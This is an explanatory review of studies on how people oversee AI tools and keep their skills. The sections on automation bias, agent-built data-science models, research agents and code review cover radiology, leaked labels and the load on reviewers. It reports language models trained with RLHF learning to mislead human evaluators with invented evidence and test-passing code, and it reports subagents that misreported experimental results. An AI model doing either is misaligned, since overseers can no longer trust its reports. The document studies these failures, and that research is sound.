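Checking whether a source supports an answer is sensible, and it helped these doctors adopt good advice. It is also much quicker than working through the case again, but a source can support one claim in an answer even when the diagnosis is wrong. The researchers didn't assign the supporting sources at random, though, so wrong answers that came with them may also have been more plausible in other ways.

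### How far seniority helped

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested whether experience protects people from wrong advice. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. They saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made up the suggestions. The first ten were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

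| Radiologists | Correct rating with correct advice | Correct rating with wrong advice | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 points |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 points |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 points |

The most and least experienced radiologists were less than 3 points apart in accuracy when the tool's advice was correct, but almost 26 points apart when it was wrong. A hospital that compared its staff only on cases where the tool was right might conclude that experience no longer mattered.

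Even so, the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the cases with wrong advice wrong. Moderate experience helped very little.

Experience offered more protection in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers checked brain scans for aneurysms, bulges in an artery that can burst. On some scans, the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of these scans as unremarkable without AI, but only 23% with the false marks. The share fell from 60% to 47% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% for very experienced readers. Each figure comes from only 30 readings, so the false marks may affect very experienced readers in ways the study didn't detect.

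The kind of error may explain some of the difference between the two studies. An expert can examine a false mark on a scan and dismiss it, but has to search the whole image again to find something the tool missed. *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, reports that the typical reader found 39% of cancers instead of 71% when an AI wrongly indicated that the mammograms showed no cancer. Eye tracking showed that readers also spent less time looking at those cancers.

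These experiments make errors look more common than they usually are. In the mammography study, 30% of the later suggestions were wrong, and in the Pakistani trial, half of the altered group's cases had errors. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists used a model that made its own mistakes. The model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings (2.3%), and the researchers counted only 12 in which adopting its error did harm. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) likewise found that doctors rarely gave up a correct diagnosis when the AI was wrong. Those who did had often seen its output early and with little help interpreting it.

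The low number of harmful errors doesn't prove that the pathologists were good at catching them, because a model's own mistakes may fall mostly on hard cases that a pathologist might have got wrong anyway. Planted errors can fall on cases that the pathologist would otherwise have got right, so experiments that use them are better for measuring how far people follow bad advice. Trials of working tools are better for estimating how much harm bad advice does.

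In a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, Dratsch suggests safeguards including showing how probable each output is and teaching users how the system reasons. Explanations may not help much, though. According to AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, clinicians who saw predictions from a deliberately biased AI were right 61.7% of the time, and adding explanations raised this only to 63.9%, a difference that could be due to chance.

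### A data-science task with a hidden flaw

Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, watched people direct an agent, whereas participants in the medical experiments received a finished recommendation. The researchers asked 20 professionals at a large technology company to think aloud while working on a task the company had used to hire data scientists. Five were data scientists, and the rest were software engineers, product managers and designers. All used the same coding agent, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

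Participants had 30 minutes to build a model that predicts which employees will leave. The data didn't record who had left, as stated in the instructions, so they had to find a reasonable substitute. When the researchers gave the agent the instructions with no further guidance, it made the serious mistake of inventing a label for employees likely to leave, then predicting that label from the same variables it had used to create it.

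For example, an agent might label everyone who works more than 50 hours a week as likely to leave, then train a model to predict that label from working hours. The model will be right almost every time, but only because it has recovered the agent's rule. Statisticians call this label leakage, and it is hard to see in a finished report because it produces impressive accuracy figures.

Fifteen participants got as far as training a model, and 11 of them trained one with this flaw and didn't notice. They included four of the six experts and seven of the nine novices who got that far. (The researchers classed people as experts by their self-rated data-science experience and confidence, not by job title.) Only two participants noticed or deliberately avoided the problem, and both were data scientists.

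The researchers also scored how much of the task each person completed and how valid the work was. How people reviewed the agent's work was closely related to how much they completed.

| How they reviewed the agent's work | People | Experts among them | Completed | Validity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looked it over superficially | 9 | 3 | 79% | 52% |
| Asked the agent questions | 6 | 1 | 46% | 53% |
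| Criticized and redirected it | 4 | 4 | 16% | 62% |

(The remaining participant refused to have the agent build anything.)

Experts more often left the task unfinished so they could explore the data and question the agent's choices. One data scientist understood everything he had built but completed only an eighth of the task. Two designers completed all of it but couldn't explain how their models worked. One of the designers had asked the agent to confirm that it had met all the requirements, but this didn't reveal the flaw.

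Experts didn't always check carefully. Three of the eight experts scored zero on questions about their own work. One had handed everything to several agents and ran out of time to review the result.

Ma and colleagues conclude that people who delegated more finished more but were also more likely to produce invalid work. The evidence that they finished more is fairly strong, but the evidence on validity is weaker. Participants who understood their work well had an average validity score of 62%, compared with 51% for the others, but the difference could be due to chance. The scores also left out any stage a person hadn't reached, so the higher average is partly based on work that covered less of the task.

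Participants then reviewed another flawed analysis without AI. Most noticed problems that were plain from the text, and 70% saw that the analysis had wrongly excluded people who hadn't adopted a piece of software. But nobody noticed that the text discussed a negative correlation when the figures, such as −0.005, showed practically none. To notice this, they had to compare the claim with the numbers, a check people evidently skip even when no agent is involved.

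The study shows that experienced professionals can miss a serious error, and the recordings show how it happened, but 20 people are too few to reliably estimate how often it happens. If one more expert had caught the flaw, the share of experts who missed it would have fallen from 67% to 50%. People also chose how much to delegate, so we don't know whether delegation caused their poor understanding or whether those who understood less delegated more.

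Ma and colleagues chose a task that the agent fails by default, and gave people half an hour for work that job applicants had days to do. Someone with a week might both finish the task and check the result. The researchers present their findings as hypotheses for larger studies.

### Models trained to win approval

Mistakes may become harder to catch if developers train models on the judgments of people who miss errors. Many developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for answers that people, or a program imitating them, approve of. If reviewers overlook a certain kind of mistake, the model can get as much reward for hiding it as for avoiding it.

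Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with two models that were small by 2024 standards. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and the other wrote programs. Thirty-five experienced readers judged the answers from before and after RLHF, with three minutes per question. Ten students with programming experience did the same for the programs, with ten minutes per program.

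| Task and source of the reward | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences of chatbot users | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

People approved a larger share of the trained models' answers overall, but the answers were hardly any more accurate. When answering questions, the trained model gave more consistent arguments for wrong answers and made up more convincing evidence. On the programming task, it wrote code that was harder to read and that passed the simple tests students tended to try. The students spent slightly longer on these programs and wrote slightly more tests, but they still made more mistakes in judging them.

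When Wen and colleagues rewarded a model for being correct rather than for winning reviewers' approval, it misled people far less often, so the problem seems to come from rewarding the approval of fallible reviewers. They didn't compare more and less skilled reviewers, so their results don't show whether experts would have been misled less often. The short time limits also made it hard for reviewers to do more than a quick check.

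Later evidence on whether newer systems mislead their reviewers is indirect and mixed. Presentation also persuaded the doctors who gave up correct answers when the model cited a supporting source, but that study didn't examine how training had affected the model. In a 2026 experiment, though, research agents seem to have been fairly honest about poor results.

### Reviewers who had already answered the question

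For that experiment, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, 2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They gave each question to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 to spend on the model. The papers' original authors then reviewed what the agents had written.

The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, with almost no human help. But the original authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. One agent studied how to detect when new data differ from the data a model was built for. After a few of its ideas failed, it argued that the general approach couldn't work. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". Both reviewers also found the writing so dense that it was hard to tell what mattered.

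Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to make their papers look better. The agents dropped their more exciting claims when the evidence contradicted them. Subagents, which did parts of the work, misreported results five times, but the main agent caught it each time.

Skilled people caught the mistakes in this case, but they had the unusual advantage of having spent months on the same questions. Even so, a thorough review took them days. Ordinary reviewers are less reliable. In 2014 and again in 2021, NeurIPS had two committees assess the same papers, and the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

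The agents also had AI reviewers, which raised many of the same objections as the human experts. But the AI reviewers listed fatal flaws alongside minor ones, and the agents responded mostly by adding caveats instead of starting again. The human experts' main advantage was knowing which objections should have stopped the project. Because both papers were poor, the experiment can't show whether the AI reviewers would have recognized a good one.

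The authors knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Some of the researchers were also already known for doubting that AI will soon automate its own development. Two papers are a very small sample. The researchers repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw many of the same failings.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Software can find errors in mathematical proofs without relying on an expert's patience. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, many of them with proofs in Lean, a programming language for writing mathematics. A small program checks that every step of a Lean proof follows from earlier steps by fixed rules. OpenAI warned that the results without Lean proofs could contain errors.

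A mathematician who trusts the checking program doesn't have to follow the argument at all. When errors are this easy to detect, even a very unreliable tool can be useful. If checking the 30-minute task took two minutes instead of 20, it would be worthwhile at a 10% error rate whenever a missed error wasted more than 50 minutes, instead of 230. Using the tool and checking its work would also be faster than doing the task by hand unless the tool was wrong more than 93% of the time.

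A person still has to judge whether the formal statement means what it is supposed to mean. For example, 2 − 3 equals 0 in Lean's natural numbers, because they don't include negative numbers. Someone who overlooks this can write a valid proof of a claim they didn't intend. A proof may also rest on extra assumptions. Lean can list them, but a mathematician has to decide whether they are acceptable. Lean also can't determine whether a result is new or important.

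Most professional work can't be formally proved correct. No program can prove from an X-ray whether a patient has a tumour, or from a spreadsheet which brand a company should back. Parts of the work can still be checked automatically. In the data-science task, a short script could have tested whether any variable used to create the label was also a predictor, but the operator would have had to know about label leakage to ask for that test.

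## Whether operators keep their skill while using the tool

Data scientists usually learn about label leakage by building models themselves. If an agent builds the models instead, experienced data scientists may forget how to spot leakage, and new ones may never learn.

Most of the trials described so far lasted between an hour and a few months, and most participants had learned their work before they had the tool. If good results depend on the operator's skill, and using the tool erodes that skill, these trials overstate what the same tool would add a few years later. The evidence that beginners fail to acquire skills when they use AI is stronger than the evidence that experienced people lose them, partly because researchers can test beginners within hours or weeks.

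### An argument from the control room

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes how operators of automated industrial plants and aircraft can lose their skill. Engineers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate, then leave the operator to watch the system and take over when it fails. Taking over requires more skill than usual because something has already gone wrong, but the operator has had less practice than someone who runs the plant by hand every day.

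An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new level with a few adjustments, while a beginner keeps overshooting. An expert who has only watched the process run for a long time may start to overshoot too. She then can't easily tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault in the plant or from her own clumsy adjustment.

Knowledge also fades, because people find it easier to recall what they use often. Bainbridge thought operators could properly understand a plant only by running it and seeing the results. She reported a concern that the automated plants of her time relied on people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations of operators wouldn't have those skills.

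She proposed a short period of manual control in every shift or, failing that, practice on a simulator. She thought the most reliable systems might need the most spending on training, because their operators would rarely have to step in.

Bainbridge didn't measure how quickly people lose these skills. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a 2018 study of accountants who had used a non-AI automated system for more than ten years. By the time they lost access to it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

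### Experienced doctors on days without AI

A study of doctors in Poland suggests that skill can start to decline much sooner. Each doctor had performed at least 2,000 colonoscopies. Their clinics introduced an AI system that flags adenomas, bowel growths that can become cancerous. The system was available only on some days.

In the three months before the system arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without AI, a fall of about a fifth.

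The study was observational, and the patients before and after were different people. If clinics scheduled higher-risk patients on days with AI, detection on the other days would fall even if the doctors were just as skilled as before. But the mix of patients would have to change a lot to explain the whole fall. For example, if doctors found adenomas in 40% of high-risk patients and 20% of the rest, the share of high-risk patients would have to drop from 42% to 12%. A smaller change could still explain part of the fall. One of the researchers, Yuichi Mori, told Lenharo that more studies are needed to confirm the effect.

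Even if the decline is real, three months is a short time to lose an ability built over thousands of procedures. The researchers suggest that doctors who get used to AI become "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" without it. A lapse in attention might be easier to reverse than a loss of ability, but the effect on patients would be the same while it lasted.

These doctors also kept working without AI on some days, which is close to the regular manual practice Bainbridge recommended. If the fall reflects a change in the doctors, occasional practice wasn't enough to prevent it.

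### School students who practised with a chatbot

In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024), Bastani, Bastani and colleagues tested whether people learn a skill when AI helps them practise it. According to PsyPost, they worked with nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes at a high school in Turkey in autumn 2023. Four 90-minute sessions covered about 15% of the semester's maths.

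One group of students practised with textbooks and notes. A second could also use GPT Base, a GPT-4 chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT. The third had GPT Tutor, which Knowledge at Wharton describes as the same kind of chatbot, but built with input from teachers and designed to give hints instead of answers. All the students later took an exam without AI.

| Tool | Practice score, compared with students without AI | Exam score, compared with students without AI |
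|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Guided tutor | 127% higher | no significant difference |

These percentages are relative to the scores of students without AI. If those students averaged 60 on the exam, students who had used the unrestricted chatbot would have averaged about 50. Bastani and colleagues think the chatbot users had relied on it as a "crutch" during practice.

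Students who used the guided tutor avoided this loss. Their practice scores more than doubled, but they did no better on the exam than students who had never used AI. A school that judged either tool by practice scores would have badly overestimated how much its students had learned.

The tutor differed from the chatbot in two ways, the teachers' input and the hints, so the experiment can't show which of them prevented the loss. The students who used the chatbot seem to have missed some of the practice that the other students got, but the experiment doesn't show that they lost any maths they already knew.

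### Programmers learning a new library

Professionals also have to learn new things at work. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 programmers two short tasks with Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once that none of them had used before. Half of them, chosen at random, could ask an assistant based on GPT-4o that was able to write complete, correct solutions. Everyone could search the web and had up to 35 minutes.

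The programmers then took a quiz without AI. According to Lenharo, those who had used the assistant averaged 50% and the others 67%. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points, not 17. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code.

The assistant didn't clearly save time to make up for this. People who had it finished slightly sooner on average, but the difference could be due to chance. It did help people finish, since everyone who had it completed both tasks, while four of the 26 people without it ran out of time.

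Shen and Tamkin think people without AI learned more because they ran into more errors. The typical programmer without the assistant ran into three, compared with one for those who had it. Many of the extra errors involved concepts that the quiz tested, and people had to understand those concepts to fix them.

How much people learned also varied with how they used the assistant. The researchers watched recordings of the sessions and sorted most of the users into six groups.

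| How people used the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
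| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

The 12 people in the last three rows averaged about 69%, much the same as programmers without AI, while the 12 in the first three rows averaged 33%. Asking for explanations may therefore protect learning without adding much time. Typing out the assistant's code by hand instead of pasting it made no noticeable difference.

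But people chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for explanations may have been more curious or more capable, and might have scored well above 67% without AI. In that case, the assistant could have reduced their learning too. The groups are also tiny, and the 86% comes from two people.

The quiz came straight after the tasks, and participants got the same fee however much they learned. Someone who needed Trio for their job might have concentrated more. Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less with agents, which need less human participation than a chat assistant, but they didn't test any agents.

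In their first two pilots, about a quarter to a third of the people told not to use AI used it anyway, so employers who want staff to practise without AI may find that some do not comply.

### Consultants who borrowed a data scientist's skills

The programmers already had the basic skills for their tasks. In *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues studied people working further outside their field. They gave Boston Consulting Group consultants, most of whom reported no coding experience, tasks that the firm would normally give to data scientists. Each consultant got two of three tasks (coding, statistics and prediction) and had 90 minutes for each. The researchers designed the tasks so that ChatGPT couldn't solve them on its own.

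The researchers randomly assigned consultants to work with ChatGPT or with public resources such as Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. Both groups had 20 minutes of training. Those with ChatGPT scored 49 percentage points higher on coding, 20 points higher on statistics and 17 higher on prediction. Consultants who used ChatGPT and already had some coding skill did as well as data scientists working without AI on coding and statistics, but not on prediction.

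Afterwards, everyone answered technical questions without ChatGPT. Wiles and colleagues found no sign that the consultants who had used it knew more than the others. The researchers compare ChatGPT to an exoskeleton, a wearable frame that helps a person move but leaves them no stronger when they take it off.

This result is milder than those from the exam in Turkey and the Trio quiz, where people who had used AI did worse than those who hadn't. The consultants in the comparison group may also have learned little about data science in three hours, in which case the ChatGPT users had little to miss out on.

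Afterward, the consultants who had used ChatGPT were more overconfident in its abilities than the others, and worse at guessing which kinds of problem it could solve. Using a tool successfully therefore doesn't necessarily teach people when to trust it.

Of the 986 consultants in the trial, only 487 submitted work on the tasks. (The abstract gives a sample of 573.) If struggling consultants were more likely to drop out of one group than the other, the comparison between the groups would be biased.

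### How a better tool can lower output later

None of these studies lasted long enough to show what happens when a whole workforce uses AI for years. Aouad and colleagues explore this with a mathematical model in which output depends on effort, skill and the tool. People work until further effort isn't worth it, so a better tool lets them work less. Skill grows with effort and fades at a steady rate.

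In a simplified example, a worker's input is the sum of their effort, their skill and the tool's level. Output equals input up to 10. Above 10, each extra unit of input adds only half a unit of output, which isn't worth the effort. Without a tool, novices with a skill of 1 put in 9 units of effort and skilled workers with a skill of 7 put in 3, so everyone produces 10.

Suppose novices become skilled at a rate of 0.2 plus their effort, and skilled workers fall back at a rate of 3.8. Without a tool, novices' effort is 9, so they become skilled at a rate of 9.2, and the long-run share of skilled workers is 9.2 / (9.2 + 3.8), or 71%. The table shows average output when a tool first arrives, with 71% of workers still skilled, and again after that share has adjusted.

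| Tool's level | Novices' effort | Skilled workers in the long run | Output at first | Output in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 9 | 71% | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 6 | 3 | 46% | 11.1 | 10.7 |
| 9 | 0 | 5% | 12.1 | 10.2 |
| 12 | 0 | 5% | 13.6 | 11.7 |

An experiment run just after the level 9 tool arrived would measure a gain of 2.1, but only about 0.2 of that would last. In the long run, the firm would produce more with the level 6 tool, because novices would still have to make some effort and many would become skilled. A level 12 tool would raise output again because it would more than make up for the lost skill.

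In the model, more help from a reliable tool never increases the share of skilled workers in the long run. Output also falls, but only if the tool slows learning by a larger percentage than it increases skilled workers' lead in output, and skills fade quickly enough. Aouad and colleagues therefore think a decline is more likely for advanced or newly learned skills, such as using a new Python library, than for basic skills that people rarely forget.

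A tool that sometimes fails can also widen the gap in skill between workers over time, even if it narrows the gap in their output at first. Skilled workers notice when the tool has failed and do the work themselves, which keeps them in practice. Novices can't tell when it has failed, so if failures are rare, they make no effort and learn nothing. Eventually, most workers may be either highly skilled or unskilled, with few in between.

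In the model, all effort counts as practice, but in the Trio experiment, the programmers who repeatedly asked the assistant to fix their code took the longest and learned the least.

AI doesn't always reduce effort, since checking its work takes effort that could help operators keep some of their knowledge. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026), 20 software developers had to understand unfamiliar code with and without AI. They reacted 11.2% more slowly to a signal they felt on the skin when they had AI, a sign that they were working harder mentally, but they rated the work as about equally difficult. The experiment couldn't show whether the extra effort taught them anything, because nearly everyone did well on the final questions.

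### When people learn from the tool

The model also leaves out the possibility that people learn from using a tool. The customer-support workers described earlier kept some of their extra speed during outages, and the Argentine adults who had used an assistant did no worse on later questions without it.

*When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026) suggests that feedback may explain why the support workers did better than the Turkish students. A worker who edits a suggested reply sees how the customer reacts and can use what she learned in the next chat, while a student who copies a solution skips the practice the exercise was meant to provide. No study has compared these explanations directly, and the outages weren't a randomized test of what workers remembered.

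AI can also help people learn maths. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, an experiment with 274 people, those who got help written by ChatGPT improved by 17%, compared with 1.85% for those who got no help. They also improved more than those who got help written by human tutors, but that difference could be due to chance. The Turkish students without AI had textbooks and notes, so they were harder to outperform than people with no help.

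People may not learn any better with a more capable model. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, which pools earlier studies, found no significant difference in learning outcomes between model versions, or between short and long periods of use.

In ordinary programming, AI seems to replace some kinds of practice more than others. Developers surveyed for *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) said that with AI they searched documentation and stepped through code with a debugger less often, but found and fixed bugs about as much as before. They also said they more often lost track of what their code was supposed to do.

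In *ChatGPT*, Anderson (2026) watched ten advanced students extend a large program, five of them with AI. All 25 of the problem-solving behaviours Anderson identified appeared in both groups. With so few students, this shows only that people can still practise these skills while using AI, though they may do so less often than people working without it.

Some of these losses may not matter. Satellite navigation has weakened people's ability to find their own way, as Lenharo notes, and most drivers accept that. A programmer who no longer remembers the documentation can look it up. Losing the ability to find errors is more serious, because operators need it to check the tool's work. Shen and Tamkin found the largest gap in this skill.

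## Whether operator skill matters less as tools improve

Losing the ability to find errors would matter less if tools made fewer of them. One prediction is that better tools will need less direction and checking, until an unskilled operator gets much the same results as a skilled one. Another is that skill will matter more, because people will give better tools larger tasks and each human decision will affect more of the work. An operator who used to decide how to write one function may now decide how a whole program should work, and a bad decision wastes far more work.

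Both could be right. Suppose a tool does tasks that would take a person an hour, and one task in five depends on a decision that only the operator can make. Skilled operators get it right 90% of the time and unskilled ones 60%, and a wrong decision wastes the whole task. Unskilled operators then lose an average of 0.2 × 0.3 × 60 minutes, or 3.6 minutes, more per task than skilled ones, which is 6% of the work.

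A later tool does tasks that would take a person 40 hours, and only one in twenty depends on such a decision. An operator's lack of skill now wastes 1.5% of the work, or an average of 36 minutes per task. If each task takes about as much of the operator's time as before, her skill affects a smaller share of the output but saves ten times as much work per hour of her time.

### What happened in chess

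Chess is the usual precedent, because computers there went from weak players to unbeatable ones within a few decades. The future world champion Garry Kasparov beat 32 chess computers at once in 1985, but lost a match to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997. In *The Chess Master and the Computer*, Kasparov (2010) recalls wondering what would happen if people and computers played as partners. He drew one match 3–3 in which both players could consult a computer, and concluded that the computer had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics.

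An online "freestyle" chess tournament in 2005 let people enter with any mix of players and computers. Two American amateurs with three computers won it, against grandmasters and more powerful machines. *Garry Kasparov on the role of computers in the future of chess* quotes Kasparov, who credits the amateurs' skill at "coaching" their computers. Their skill at working with the computers seems to have mattered more than the grandmasters' knowledge of chess.

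*Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* compares 850 performances from eight freestyle events between 2005 and 2008 with about as many by computers alone in the same years, using a later chess program, Stockfish 4, to judge the moves. Freestyle teams took 85 of the top 100 places for choosing the same moves as Stockfish, but they did slightly worse than the computers on two measures of how serious their mistakes were. Much of the computers' strength on those measures came from one series of matches in which they had more thinking time than the freestyle teams had. With equal time, the teams might have done better than the computers.

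Nobody seems to have measured when human help stopped being useful in chess. *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, reports that chess programs had for years been too strong to benefit from human help. People had mostly contributed by choosing between programs that disagreed, and a program now makes that choice too. The advantage of adding a human therefore ended sometime between the late 2000s and the early 2020s.

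Correspondence chess, where players have days for each move, may have been an exception. According to ChessBase's *Talking modern correspondence chess*, players and programs work out openings together, although the article also recommends a database of such games. A former highly ranked player argues in *Do humans still provide value in correspondence chess* that people can find mistakes in published openings and lead opponents into them. Results can't easily show whether players' skill matters because so many games are draws, including every game in one tournament group reported in 2017.

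Evidence from chess supports the first prediction, at least for a task that stays the same. The fact-checking experiment described earlier also supports it, since Agarwal and colleagues estimate that human help would add very little to a leading model from mid-2026. But in chess, the game and the definition of winning stay the same however strong the program becomes. A company with a better tool can use it for work that nobody would have attempted before, and someone has to decide what that work should be.

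### Developers who misjudged their own speed

Software is a better place to look for this effect, and METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, has run two trials with experienced programmers. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* reports the first. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks, each taking about two hours, in open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. They predicted how long each task would take with and without AI, and then the task was randomly assigned, with equal odds, to allow or forbid AI. Most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

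The developers took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI. They had expected it to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%. Outside experts in economics and machine learning had also predicted large savings.

These developers knew their projects so well that AI may have had little to add. The projects also averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards. Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before, so some may have lacked skill in using it.

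METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks.

| Trial | Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to June 2025 | 16 | 19% more | 2% more to 39% more |
| From August 2025, returning developers | 10 | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more |
| From August 2025, new recruits | 47 | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more |

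METR divides the time with AI by the time without it and subtracts 1, so a negative number means that AI saved time. Its post describes the returning developers' result as a speedup of "-18%", which is easy to misread as a slowdown. Moon (2026), for example, took METR's update to mean that AI still made developers slower. *METR's developer productivity research* (Bowley, 2026) corrects the opposite mistake of presenting the figure as a proven 18% boost. Both of the later intervals include zero, which means no change.

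METR considers the later data unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks he thought would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

If AI halves the time for four of a developer's eight equally long tasks and makes no difference to the rest, it saves 25% of the total time. But if the developer leaves two of the four tasks where AI helps out of the trial, the measured saving will be only 17%. METR therefore thinks its estimates probably understate how much time AI saved.

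METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have discouraged more people from taking part. Some developers left tasks unfinished when they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Others worked on something else while an agent ran, so they couldn't easily say how long a task had taken.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) tries to account for the missing developers and tasks. It estimates a speedup of about 20% under assumptions that deliberately favor a large effect, and does not present that figure as a best guess.

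METR has also surveyed people about how much AI helps them, but it warns that respondents struggle to answer complicated questions about quantities accurately (METR, 2026). In the first trial, developers were wrong even about whether AI had saved them time.

Neither trial compared strong operators with weak ones, so neither can show whether skill is becoming less important. The returning developers seem to have gone from losing time to saving it, which suggests that better tools can help even people who know their work very well. But they also had more practice with AI by then.

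### Novices in a biology laboratory

If good tools could replace skill, people with little training should be able to do skilled work with them. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a randomized trial with 153 novices in a physical laboratory. AI produced no significant gain on the main measure, with 5.2% of those using AI succeeding, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet.

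Novices gained much more on computer-based tests. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. A high score on a knowledge test may therefore poorly predict whether a novice can do the practical work.

The laboratory result is evidence against the first prediction for physical work, but only for models from mid-2025. The trial could have missed a real benefit because so few people in either group succeeded. As of October 2026, no comparable trial with 2026 models was public.

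### From writing code to reviewing it

When a tool does more of the work, people spend more of their time reviewing that work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling the number of pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed batch of changes to the shared code, which a colleague usually reviews before it is added.

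Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month to 44.3. He and colleagues compared each developer with their own past record and with coworkers in the same month, and estimated that AI was associated with a gain of about 46%. Other methods gave smaller and less certain estimates. The developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, so the size of its effect is uncertain.

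Junior engineers didn't catch up with senior ones. The number of pull requests rose by 27% among junior engineers, 42% among senior engineers and 39% among staff engineers, the level above senior, though these differences could be due to chance. If skill were quickly becoming less important, junior engineers should have gained more than the others. But job titles are only a rough measure of skill, and counting pull requests doesn't measure their quality.

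Reviewers had trouble keeping up. The company's developers produced 3.1 times as many pull requests as before, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewed them.

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | about 19% | about 84% |
| Received a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |

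The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved about twice as many without comment. The median pull request had also grown from 35 changed lines to 61. Each approval therefore covered more code, consistent with the second prediction, but reviewers seem to have examined much of it less closely.

This did no obvious damage. Developers reversed a slightly smaller share of changes than before, and after an AI-written change they were no more likely to fix a bug than to add a feature. He and colleagues point out that these measures can miss defects, service failures and hard-to-maintain code.

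*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source pull requests written by people with AI closed without an explicit review, and that those from contributors with little responsibility for the code got less scrutiny than those from core members. When people do review AI-written code, the review may take more work. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-written code went through 11.8% more rounds of review than human-written code.

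### One engineer and half a million lines of code

In May 2026, Jarred Sumner used AI agents to translate Bun, a program for running JavaScript code, from the programming language Zig into Rust. The original had 535,496 lines, according to Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026). He supervised up to 64 copies of Claude at a time, and after 11 days the new version passed all of Bun's tests. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. The AI would have cost around $165,000 at standard prices.

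Sumner mostly planned the translation and corrected the process when it went wrong. He first spent about three hours with Claude working out how each pattern in the old code should look in the new language. He tried the plan on three files before using it on all 1,448. For every agent writing code, at least two others looked for mistakes.

Early on, the agents disrupted one another's work, so Sumner changed their instructions. When they later wrote long comments to defend awkward workarounds, he told the reviewing agents to reject any code that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the problem stopped within hours. Before accepting the finished code, he checked that the tests were running.

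The translation still introduced 19 known faults, all since fixed. In one case, an agent left a temporary number in the code, which cut how many file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000. The reviewing agents and more than a million automated checks didn't prevent it.

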